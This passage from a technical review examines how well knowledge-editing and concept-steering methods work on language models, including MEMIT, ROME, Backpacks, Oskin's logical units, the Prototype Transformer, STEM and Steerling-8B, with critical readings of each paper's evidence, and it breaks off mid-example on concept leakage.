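The researchers tested MEMIT on Pythia, a family of dense models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. MEMIT requires the subject to be identified because it takes its key from the subject's last word. In the plain version of the test, MEMIT received only the example sentence and treated everything before the answer as the subject. In the other version, the researchers marked the subject, such as "Romania" in "The capital of Romania is".

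| Gain in points, 0.01% cap | MEMIT, plain (Pythia 6.9B) | MEMIT, subject marked (Pythia 6.9B) | Sense fine-tuning (Backpack 170M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 | 4.3 |
| Chief executives | 1.7 | 21.8 | 0.6 |
| Pronouns | 7.3 | 32.2 | 11.7 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Rare verbs | 1.2 | −0.2 | 15.1 |
| New people and things | −0.1 | not run | 0.6 |

Marking the subject made MEMIT almost eight times as effective on capital cities. Without the mark, MEMIT probably attached the new fact to the phrase "The capital of Romania is", which a long passage about Romania may never contain.

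The researchers call the marked version an "oracle" setting because the other editors received no such help. In the plain version, LoRA did better than MEMIT on average across the Pythia models. Leaving out the marking is fair when comparing methods that learn from raw text. But an engineer correcting a country's capital knows which word is the country, so the marked version is closer to practice for factual edits.

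The last column of the table comes from a different model, about one-fortieth the size. The paper introduces its Backpack experiments as a comparison with full fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, but its Backpack results table has no MEMIT column. MEMIT and sense fine-tuning were never run on the same model, so the figures don't show which is better. But they suggest that MEMIT is stronger on facts and sense fine-tuning on grammar, which fits how each method works.

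### Lending the edit to a larger model

A 170-million-parameter model has little practical use, and even after its most successful edit it knew far fewer capitals than an unedited GPT-J. The researchers therefore used the Backpack to correct GPT-J, which is 35 times as large. For each possible next word, they added the change caused by the edit to GPT-J's own prediction:

log p(new) = log p(GPT-J) + β [ log p(edited Backpack) − log p(original Backpack) ] + constant.

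The strength β is as close to 1 as the cap allows, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. GPT-J's weights don't change. Both Backpacks have to run alongside it, but they share the weights α, so running two takes little more compute than running one.

| Average gain in points on GPT-J | Full fine-tuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | Edited Backpack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% cap | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
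| 0.01% cap | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% cap | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

At the strictest cap, the Backpack improved GPT-J more than direct fine-tuning did, with no average decline on hard negatives. At the loosest cap, both kinds of fine-tuning did better than the Backpack. Results also varied by type of edit. At the middle cap, LoRA raised success on chief executives by 16.6 points and the Backpack by 1.0, while on rare verbs the Backpack raised it by 18.1 points and LoRA by 6.2.

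This result is useful to someone who can tolerate almost no change in a model. It doesn't make GPT-J more readable, and it may not depend on the Backpack's design. The researchers could have tested whether it does by editing a small dense transformer with LoRA and adding its changes to GPT-J in the same way. They also left MEMIT out of this comparison, although its inventors had developed it on GPT-J.

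### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

MEMIT seems to be a success for post hoc analysis, since causal tracing guided the choice of layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME at various layers to replace it with a false one. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where it locates the fact.

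The tracing results did not predict which facts would be easier to edit. In layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but the edits still worked.

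One reason for caution is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on rephrased questions and damage to similar subjects. They also tried MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because a fact can be stored in many layers, so an edit in one can override what the others supply.

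Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the MLP layers and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the researchers correctly located the original fact. Sense fine-tuning needs a similar check. Its importance score uses weights that directly affect the output, but the results don't compare the chosen sense vectors with random ones.

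### Locate-and-edit methods in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, researchers had found that repeated edits degrade a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as MEMIT edits GPT-J one fact at a time, the damage to neighbouring facts grows steadily. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that most editors preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen successive edits. After 10,000, the models produced empty or random text. The original MEMIT experiment inserted its 10,000 facts in a single batch, which does much less damage.

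Locate-and-edit remains one of the mainstream approaches, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), but recent tests have shown that its edits can be narrow. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used ROME on Qwen3-8B, a much newer model than GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer 98.4% of the time when asked directly. On questions that combine the edited fact with another one, it scored 23.9%, down from 25.0% before the edit. Fine-tuning reached 32.1% on these questions, and the paper's own editor, which learns from many earlier edits, reached 47.9%. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) similarly found that editors with high scores on the usual benchmarks did noticeably worse on a broader one.

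Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, MEMIT made nearly every edit successfully. But for other questions about the same subject, the edited models ranked the inserted answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. In the earlier example of the company that moved from Leeds to York, the model might also answer "York" when asked who runs the firm. A badly chosen learning rate makes this worse. Most locate-and-edit methods inherited a very high rate from ROME and MEMIT, and lowering it reduced these errors more than using a version of MEMIT designed to prevent them.

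Ye and colleagues also report favorable results for these methods when models answer the combined questions in a chat, instead of completing a sentence as in earlier tests. On Qwen3.5-9B, answers after ROME edits scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, compared with 49.6 after fine-tuning and 6.4 with no edit. The model usually reasoned step by step, first recalling the edited fact and then using it. More capable models also scored higher, so an edit's usefulness depends partly on how well the model can reason with it. Neither Backpack paper includes such a test, and a model with 170 million parameters probably couldn't reason through the questions.

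## Small language models with readable units

The Backpack experiments did not show whether a readable model is easier to edit than a dense one. Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tested this with a different readable design in July 2026, then again in September with less favourable results. Researchers also edited two other designs from 2026, the Prototype Transformer and STEM, but not the dense models used for comparison.

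### Units that compute "A and B"

A neuron in an ordinary transformer adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, often one called GELU. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) replaced these neurons with units that first make two judgements about the current text x:

A = σ(w_a · x), B = σ(w_b · x).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Half of the units then output A × B, which reads as "A and B", and the other half output A × (1 − B), which reads as "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the outputs are 0.72 and 0.18. Each unit multiplies a vector by its output and adds the result to the model's activations. The design restricts what a unit can detect but does not restrict this vector.

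Such a unit is easy to read only if A and B are usually close to 0 or 1. Training therefore penalises v(1 − v) for each judgement v, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. Averaged over many tokens, this penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the mean of v. A good detector that is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A unit stuck at 0 also pays nothing, and once stuck it receives almost no training signal. Many units ended up as constants. Only 2% of the judgements were still *selective*, which Oskin defines as being within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time and having a variance of at least 0.003. The model also got worse at LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Its perplexity there was 240, compared with 153 without the penalty on these units. (Perplexity is the exponential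 of the average loss, so lower is better.)

A second penalty, max(0, 1 − variance/0.003), fixes this by penalizing units that stay nearly constant. A detector that is active on 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, so it incurs no penalty. The new penalty raised the share of selective units to 25% and lowered perplexity to 144. Oskin then let each unit learn its own mixture of the logical operation and GELU, and the share rose to 78%. The average unit in this final model is about four-fifths logical operation, so "A and B" describes it only approximately.

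The model has 125 million parameters and performs about as well as an ordinary transformer of that size. The 78% is a proxy score, and a clean detector may still have no clear meaning. When Oskin decoded the units' outputs into words, only 39% pointed to a category that a person could name. Correcting for differences between the layers' coordinates raised this to 65%.

### Where the factor of 184 comes from

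To test editing, Oskin picked a unit and added a multiple of a word's embedding to the vector that the unit writes, which makes the word more likely wherever the unit is active. Oskin made the same edit to neurons in a dense baseline, a GELU transformer of the same size trained on the same text. For each unit, Oskin adjusted the strength until the effect where the unit was active reached 2.0 nats, which multiplies the odds of the word by about seven. The edits were therefore equally successful in both models by this narrow measure.

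Locality was the average change in the model's predictions at positions where the edited unit was not active, measured by KL divergence. In the first half of the network, the readable units had little or no advantage, and three of those six layers had no unit active enough to edit. In layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), editing the readable units caused 184 times less off-target change than editing the dense model's neurons, and in the last three layers it caused 52 times less.

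These ratios make the advantage look larger than it is, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Suppose a word has a probability of 1%, and an edit raises its score by 0.5 where the edit should have no effect. The divergence is about 0.0015. If it raises the score by only 0.05, the divergence is about 0.000013, so a tenfold reduction in leakage appears as a more than hundredfold reduction in divergence.

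The measure also leaves out the positions where the unit is active. When Oskin included them, the average change was 0.019 for the readable model and 0.026 for the dense one, a ratio of only 1.4. With readable units, the change fell more reliably in the right places, but its total was only a little smaller. That is still useful to someone who wants a narrow edit. However, promoting one word wherever a unit is active is very different from correcting a fact, and the test included no rephrased questions. It also didn't apply ROME, MEMIT or fine-tuning to the dense model, and each model came from a single training run.

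The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that readability makes edits precise. Edits to units that were clearly on or off tended to cause less off-target change (rank correlation −0.56), but edits to units whose output people could name tended to cause more (+0.48). An edit stays local because the unit is inactive elsewhere, whether or not anyone understands it.

### A harder test in September

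In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) repeated the promotion test with several training runs and added more demanding edits. This time the readable model used only logical operations, with no GELU. All eight of its runs reached a perplexity between 19.2 and 19.4. Five of the eight dense runs trained properly and reached 19.0 to 19.7, so neither model was visibly more capable at this size.

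| Edit in Oskin's September paper | Dense model (GELU) | Logical units |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a word: off-target change at equal effect | 0.023 and 0.085 (two runs) | 0.003 to 0.005 (three runs) |
| Add a new association, no repairs | 25% succeed | 0% succeed |
| Add a new association, best repairs | 75% succeed | 33% succeed |
| Add an association that depends on an earlier word | 28 of 90 succeed | 31 of 90 succeed |

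The logical units again caused less off-target change when used to promote a word, but Oskin now puts the advantage at five to twenty times. The logic may not be the cause, because models with ordinary one-input neurons had about as little off-target change (0.003 and 0.006) when Oskin trained them with softplus, a curve that always rises, instead of GELU. These models also bounded the values that their attention heads carry, so softplus wasn't their only difference from the dense baseline.

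Adding an association means teaching the model to predict word B after word A, where both are arbitrary common words. Oskin took a spare unit that was almost never active and made it promote B in response to A. An attempt succeeded if B entered the top ten predictions after A without being promoted elsewhere, and if the loss on other text rose by less than 10%. Oskin tested 23 word pairs at five depths and five strengths.

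The logical units failed because their bounded outputs, which make them readable, are never fully off. With no input, σ gives 0.5, so A × B is 0.25 and the unit promotes the new word everywhere. A GELU neuron with no input outputs zero. Oskin tried subtracting a threshold from the unit's input, so that it switches off more fully, and adjusting nearby units to cancel the constant signal that remains. The dense model did best with the threshold alone, while the logical units needed both repairs and still succeeded less than half as often.

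The dependent association tests a claim Oskin made in July, after making one unit respond to contexts that mentioned both "king" and "France". The unit's output reached 0.35 when both words were present and was exactly zero with only one. Oskin argued that a GELU neuron could not do this because it has a single weighted sum. But a sum with a threshold can also represent "and". If each word adds 1 and the threshold is 1.5, only the two together exceed it. The September test used this method on the dense model. The edit had to promote B after A only if a third word had appeared within the previous 48 tokens, and Oskin installed an attention head to carry that information forward. The two models succeeded about equally often, and the dense model distinguished more sharply between contexts with and without the third word. Without the attention head, the edit succeeded in none of the 90 attempts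 on the dense model and one on the logical model, so the successes depended on the earlier word.

Oskin also edited the dense model with a standard method, ROME's rank-one update. A quick version of it brought the new word into the top ten but raised loss on other text by 0.068 nats. Writing to one spare neuron achieved the same while raising that loss by 0.0016 nats, about a fortieth as much. The full version of ROME, which optimises the value it inserts, brought the word to first place but raised the loss by 0.611 nats.

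This result favours analysing ordinary networks, because the edit that needs fewer resources works on an unmodified dense model and uses only that model's weights and average activations. But it isn't a fair test of ROME on facts, because both methods edited layer 10 of a 12-layer model, which is later than ROME usually edits, and the task was to link arbitrary words instead of changing facts about named subjects.

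### Channels in the Prototype Transformer

Oskin's logical units replace a transformer's neurons. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, kept the ordinary neurons and replaced attention. Each layer of their model, ProtoT, has 32 channels, and each channel has a prototype, which is a learned vector. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these correspond to no particular training example. Information passes through a layer in three steps:

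1. Each token j divides its content among the channels according to its similarity to their prototypes. Channel k gets a share w_jk, and a token's shares add up to 1.
2. Each channel keeps a running average of what it has received, m_k = Σⱼ β_k^(i−j) w_jk V(xⱼ) / Σⱼ β_k^(i−j) w_jk. The sums run over the tokens before the current position i. V(xⱼ) is the content of token j, and β_k, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the channel forgets.
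3. The current token reads from the channels, using a second set of similarities to decide how much to take from each.

The researchers trained ProtoT and a LLaMA-style dense transformer of the same depth and width on the same data. ProtoT had worse perplexity (29.5 against 25.8) and a lower score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks (67.6 against 71.6), but an AI judge preferred the text ProtoT generated.

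To compare readability, GPT-5.1 read the texts that most activated each prototype and rated how clearly one theme stood out, from 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.9 for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model and 5.0 for the dense model's attention heads. The lead is modest, the score is a proxy for readability, and no person used the themes in a task.

The editing experiments switched off one prototype's channel, or replaced the prototype with random numbers, and measured the change in the probability of a related word. One prototype in layer 9 responded to text about women and girls. The table shows how blocking this prototype's input changed the probability of "women" in the five test sentences where that probability was at least 1% before the edit.

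| Sentence in Yordanov and colleagues | Probability of "women" before | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities in sport | 3.2% | −16.6% |
| Empowerment in science | 4.2% | +1.4% |
| Protection of rights | 13.5% | −2.3% |
| Equal opportunities | 10.1% | +3.5% |
| Effects of climate change | 11.9% | −1.7% |

The changes are relative, so the largest takes the probability from 3.2% to 2.7%. It occurs in the sentence that activates the prototype most strongly. The average change over the other four sentences is +0.2%. A second prototype, which responds to text about men, has the opposite effect on the first sentence (+17.0%) but mixed effects on the rest.

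The results for "COVID" are even less consistent. The researchers trained the model three times, found a prototype related to the pandemic each time, and blocked it. They report an average change of −4.5%, but that average uses only the most negative of the three models' results for each sentence. The average of all 41 published changes is −0.2%, and individual changes range from −22% to +27%. The prototype for New Zealand gives the best evidence of a real effect. Blocking it lowered the probability of "Zealand" by 10% on average, but the test had only four sentences.

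The paper describes its edits as "highly surgical" because perplexity usually changed by less than 1%. The researchers measured perplexity on the same short sentences, so they would have missed damage to other topics. An edit that barely changes its target should do little damage anyway. The researchers had already looked at the dense model's attention heads and could have switched off the one that responded most to text about women, but they didn't edit that model. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that prototypes are easier to edit.

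### STEM's swap from Spain to Germany

STEM, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, gives every token its own vector inside some of the model's layers. A modern transformer's neuron layer usually multiplies two signals computed from the current activations x:

y = W_d [ SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x) ].

Here W_d, W_g and W_u are weight matrices, SiLU is a fixed curve and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces W_u x with U[t], a vector looked up by the identity of the current token t. In a given layer, "Spain" has the same vector in every sentence, while the other signal still depends on context. A Backpack's sense vectors are also fixed, but they contribute directly to the output, whereas a STEM vector first passes through the rest of the network.

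The design does not reduce measured performance. The larger STEM model, with a third of its neuron layers replaced, averaged 56.6% on eight reasoning tests, compared with 55.8% for the dense model. The STEM model uses slightly less computation per token but stores 6.75 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

The researchers replaced the vector for "Spain" with the one for "Germany" in every STEM layer. The prompt was still "The capital of Spain is", but the most likely next word changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin". The swap needs an extra rule when the two names split into different numbers of tokens. If the new name is shorter, the program can pad it or repeat its tokens. If it is longer, the researchers choose its most informative tokens. A simpler option is to use the average of the new name's vectors at every position.

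The paper gives three examples of such swaps. With "United States of America" in the prompt, the model wrote about Prague after a swap to the Czech Republic and about London after a swap to the United Kingdom. With "United States", it wrote about Sacramento after a swap to California. The only other results the paper gives are the probabilities for Spain and Germany. Sadhukhan and colleagues write that the edits have "high reliability and low collateral change", but they report no success rate and no measure of collateral change.

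The swap also replaces one country with another instead of correcting a fact. In the earlier example of a company that moves from Leeds to York, the engineer would have to give the company the vectors of a different firm based in York. The model might then name the wrong chief executive and products. A permanent change would also apply wherever the edited tokens occur, and the vector for "United" presumably serves United Airlines as well as the United States.

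Researchers can make a very similar change to a dense model by inserting activations from a prompt about Germany, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome. STEM is more convenient because it already stores the replacement vector, so researchers don't need a second run. A useful comparison would test both methods on a few hundred pairs of countries, with questions about languages and currencies as well as capitals.

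### Measured results and illustrations

The four papers differ most in how they tested success and in what they did to the dense model.

| Paper | Evidence of success | Evidence on damage | Edits to the dense baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin, July | Word promotion, at equal effect | Predictions where the unit is inactive, and overall | The same word promotion |
| Oskin, September | Word promotion and success rates for new associations | Off-target predictions and loss on other text | The same edits, and ROME |
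| Yordanov and colleagues | Changes in five words' probabilities, on 4 to 21 sentences per concept | Perplexity of the same sentences | None |
| Sadhukhan and colleagues | Four example swaps | None | None |

Only Oskin's papers measured how well the same edit works on a readable model and a dense one. The readable units were better at promoting a word in a limited set of places, while the dense model was better at taking on a new association. Yordanov and colleagues measured real but mostly tiny effects, which illustrate how someone might edit a prototype more than they show that such edits work. The four STEM swaps are chosen examples, so they show that a swap can succeed but not how often it does.

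## Steerling-8B: steering through a built-in concept layer

In February 2026, the AI company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger language model trained on text already labelled with named concepts. The units in those small models had no names until somebody looked at what activated them. A Steerling-8B user can look up a concept such as "tenant-landlord legal relations" and turn it up or down. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that first appeared in June and was expanded in August, describes the model. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results, since it offers an invitation-only platform powered by the model, announced in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026).

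### A hidden state in three parts

Most of Steerling-8B's 8 billion parameters belong to a transformer that is no more readable than usual. It is a diffusion model, so it starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over many steps. For each position, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. A dense model would multiply h directly by an output matrix W to get a score for every token. Steerling's *concept module* first splits h into three parts:

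h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, is a sum over 33,732 known concepts. Each has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second part is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is what remains.

A separate model labelled the training text with the known concepts. Each label covers a whole passage, so training compares it with the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is the concept's activation on token t and the product runs over the passage's tokens. If two tokens have activations of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest have none, that probability is 0.7.

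Because the output step is linear, the score of each token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

In this invented example, the model is completing "My landlord refuses to return my".

| Contribution (invented) | "deposit" | "keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (activation 0.5) | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Moving house (activation 0.2) | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
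| Unknown concepts | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.0 |

"Deposit" is about three times as likely as "keys". Setting the tenancy concept to zero changes the totals to 2.1 and 2.5, which makes "keys" about 1.5 times as likely as "deposit". A user can calculate this effect in advance, as with an item in the arrest score. The residual has to stay at its old value, because recalculating it as whatever remains of h would restore the deleted contribution.

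The split is exact whatever the concepts are, because the residual makes up the difference. A sparse autoencoder plus its reconstruction error would split a dense model's final hidden state just as exactly. Steerling differs in that training pushed the model to use the labelled vectors and keep the residual small. Before instruction tuning, the known and unknown concepts together made up about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure doesn't separate the two. As with other bottleneck models, a reader still can't see why the network activated a concept.

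### Turning a concept up or down

To amplify a concept, the program scales its vector to length 1, giving a direction e. It then adds γe to the hidden state at every blank position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The same γ would affect some concepts much more than others, so the program sets

γ = τ / max_y (e · W_y),

which aims for the same largest boost, τ, to any token's score.

Suppression pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also lowers the scores of the concept's words. Simply subtracting s(e · W_v) from the score of each token v, where s is the strength, would also raise the scores of tokens that point away from the concept, because e · W_v is negative for them. When Madsen and colleagues did this with a concept about academic publishing, it suppressed "ISBN" and "Publisher" but promoted "problem" and "breakpoints".

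The gated version subtracts s · max(0, e · W_v), so it doesn't change the scores of tokens whose alignment with the concept, e · W_v, is negative. Suppose "Publisher" has a score of 5 and an alignment of 4, while "problem" has a score of 1 and an alignment of −3. With s = 2, plain subtraction changes the scores to −3 and 7, and the model would write "problem" almost everywhere. The gated version changes them to −3 and 1. It still suppresses words regardless of their meaning in context. "Press" was among the suppressed tokens, so the same setting would also discourage "Press the green button".

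### The cost in size and performance

The concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters at this size. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute, but individual models' scores varied widely. Steerling's base model scored 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), while four other models scored between 60.0 and 67.3. The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling scored 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 51.7 to 55.4 for OLMo 2, LLaDA and LLaMA3. All the comparison models are older and well behind the current leaders.

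These gaps also reflect differences in data and compute. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison between pairs of smaller models trained on the same data, with and without the concept module. The penalty for including the module was small and roughly constant. However, that early design had no residual, and Guide Labs later found that leaving it out hurt performance too much.

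### How well does steering work?

The June version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the most informative results. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the researchers steered the model towards the concept while it continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. They compared this with prompting, where they put the concept's name and description before the prompt.

Another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, rated each continuation twice on a scale from 0 to 2. Given the concept's name and description, it first rated how strongly the text expressed the concept. It then rated the text's fluency and coherence. The researchers took the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

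| Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting produced much better text and a higher combined score. About a third of the concepts never became active in the pretrained model, however strongly the researchers injected them. They attribute this to the model never having been trained with injected vectors.

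Steerling-8B's developers added four short phases of steering practice to a second stage of training. These phases rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for writing words typical of it. In a controlled comparison, the practice raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed benchmark scores. So built-in concept vectors were not enough for reliable steering, and the model had to learn to respond to them. Developers could give a dense model similar practice.

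Even after the extra training, steering only roughly matched what prompting had achieved on the weaker checkpoint. The report gives no prompting score for the improved model, which may well follow prompts better too.

The combined score can also overstate a method's performance. If half the outputs are on topic but unreadable and the other half are fluent but off topic, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, even though every output fails. Calculating the harmonic mean for each output and then averaging would give 0. By that stricter measure, steering after the extra training scored 0.963. There is no such figure for prompting.

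*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), an earlier company post, used more data, with 20 prompts for each of 100 concepts. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. But the post compared steering only with no steering, and its evidence for suppression was a single example about a landlord.

### No dense model on the same concepts

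None of these tests included steering a dense model on the same concepts, although the scaling experiments had produced suitable dense models. Guide Labs could take a small dense model and its partner with a concept module, and use the same labelled passages to find a direction for each concept in the dense model. A simple way is to subtract the average hidden state of passages without the concept from the average for passages with it. Testing both models with the same prompts and judge would then show how much the module adds. Without this test, Guide Labs can't rule out that any advantage comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because they gave bird concepts to their bottleneck models but not to their ordinary network.

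The technical report nevertheless claims that controlling output without prompts "is not possible in other existing models". Its next subsection contradicts this. It describes adding a direction to hidden states, known as *activation steering*, as "a well-established technique" and cites four papers from 2022 to 2024 that did it with directions taken from already trained models.

Methods that estimate a concept's direction from activations give different results depending on the procedure, whereas Steerling's direction is one of the model's own parameters. But the model uses that parameter in the concept module, after the last transformer layer. Steering also adds it in earlier layers, where the design doesn't guarantee that it represents the same concept. Some concepts failed to activate before the steering practice, which suggests that the missing guarantee matters.

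### Prompting, fine-tuning and post hoc directions

*AxBench* (2025) is the main benchmark for steering dense models. A typical task is to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. Simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders on it. *On representation steering* notes that methods that change internal representations lagged behind prompting, and describes later steering methods as promising but not breakthroughs. Guide Labs based its test on AxBench but scored continuations of a fixed prompt instead of answers to varied instructions, so its scores aren't comparable with the published AxBench scores.

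Other comparisons also favour prompting. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Auto Steer, a feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Across ten goals with 30 prompts each, plain instructions were about the best method overall. Auto Steer alone made the text less coherent and still produced less of the desired behaviour. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge similarity by either size or kind. Prompting steered the models most accurately and agreed best with people's judgements.

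Results for sparse autoencoders depend heavily on how researchers choose features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised method and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning. This partly rebuts the original result and gives another reason to suspect that good concept labels explain much of Steerling's success. A fair dense baseline would need both prompting and directions chosen with labels, because an autoencoder with badly chosen features is too easy to beat.

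### Diagnosing, editing and checking

Beyond control over topics, Guide Labs promises that users can see which concepts drove a bad output, find similar training passages, suppress the responsible concept and check the result, all without retraining. The technical report describes this loop and illustrates its parts, but doesn't measure how often users find the right concept, how often they blame the wrong one or how long a repair takes. The researchers also claim only that the training passages are similar to the output, not that they caused it.

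Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the closest thing to a measurement. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects, concept control reduced the share that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The company says this result was better than that of a LLaMA-8B model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

This tests the fix but not the diagnosis, because part of the method was to copy the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response, which requires no understanding of why the original answer was harmful. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so the test also needed harmless prompts, and the post reports none. The fine-tuned LLaMA is a useful dense comparison, but it is a different base model, and nobody steered it. A simpler control would have been to prompt Steerling to refuse dangerous requests.

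### An independent test on medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct real mistakes made by Steerling and by a dense model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They gave both models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. They then intervened on each model and counted how many missed hazards it now detected and how many of its earlier correct detections it lost.

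For Steerling, they replaced the activations of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard. For Qwen, they tried sparse-autoencoder features and two versions of activation steering. Both versions added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The table shows each version at its best-performing strength. The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by a doctor.

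| Intervention in Basu and colleagues | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Hazard concepts did no better than random ones in Steerling. The 17 corrections also came from turning hazard concepts off, the opposite of what a user would try. Chance may explain most of the changes. Steerling detected 36% of these hazards before steering, so redrawing every answer at random with that success rate would correct about 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. Steering with random concepts produced similar figures, 31% and 62%. The researchers seem to have sampled Steerling's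 answers with some randomness but made Qwen's steered answers deterministic. A second run of Steerling without steering would have shown how much its answers vary by chance.

Qwen's lead is also hard to interpret. Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, while the Steerling release was a base model. The researchers calculated Qwen's steering directions from the same cases they used to test them, but left out the case being tested when choosing Steerling's concepts. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". With a more flexible list, Qwen's original detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had detected about half of the hazards it was first scored as missing, and some of the corrections may have been changes in wording. The comparison also counts only hazards, so a direction that made Qwen recommend urgent care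 to everyone would score very well.

Steerling's library of 33,732 concepts covers topics from across the web, code and academic writing, so only a few should apply to any one patient's message. Basu and colleagues mistakenly describe the library as medical. They suggest that its concepts contribute too little to the output, citing the 99.92% of activations that were below 0.01, but activations this low don't show that the concepts are unused. The chosen concepts also did no better than random ones, which is more serious evidence against this way of correcting Steerling, though the experiment didn't test the injection method that Guide Labs later reported.

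## Faults that transparent models can hide

Steerling's hazard concepts had suitable names, but changing them corrected no more mistakes than changing random concepts did. A part of a model can have a name, a visible weight and a direct effect on the output without doing what its name suggests. Anyone who debugs the model by reading that part will miss the fault or blame the wrong thing.

### When a concept's value carries the answer

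Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries more information than its name covers. It is easy to miss because concept values are usually *soft*, meaning they can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but people count anything above 0.5 as "present".

In an invented example, a bottleneck model distinguishes Savannah sparrows from song sparrows using two concepts, a striped chest and a pale eyebrow. Every bird in the data has both, so the true values can't separate the species. But the dense network that predicts the concepts has learned to recognise the species from the background. It gives one concept 0.99 and the other 0.51, and which one gets the higher value depends on the species. The second part of the model computes the log-odds of Savannah as

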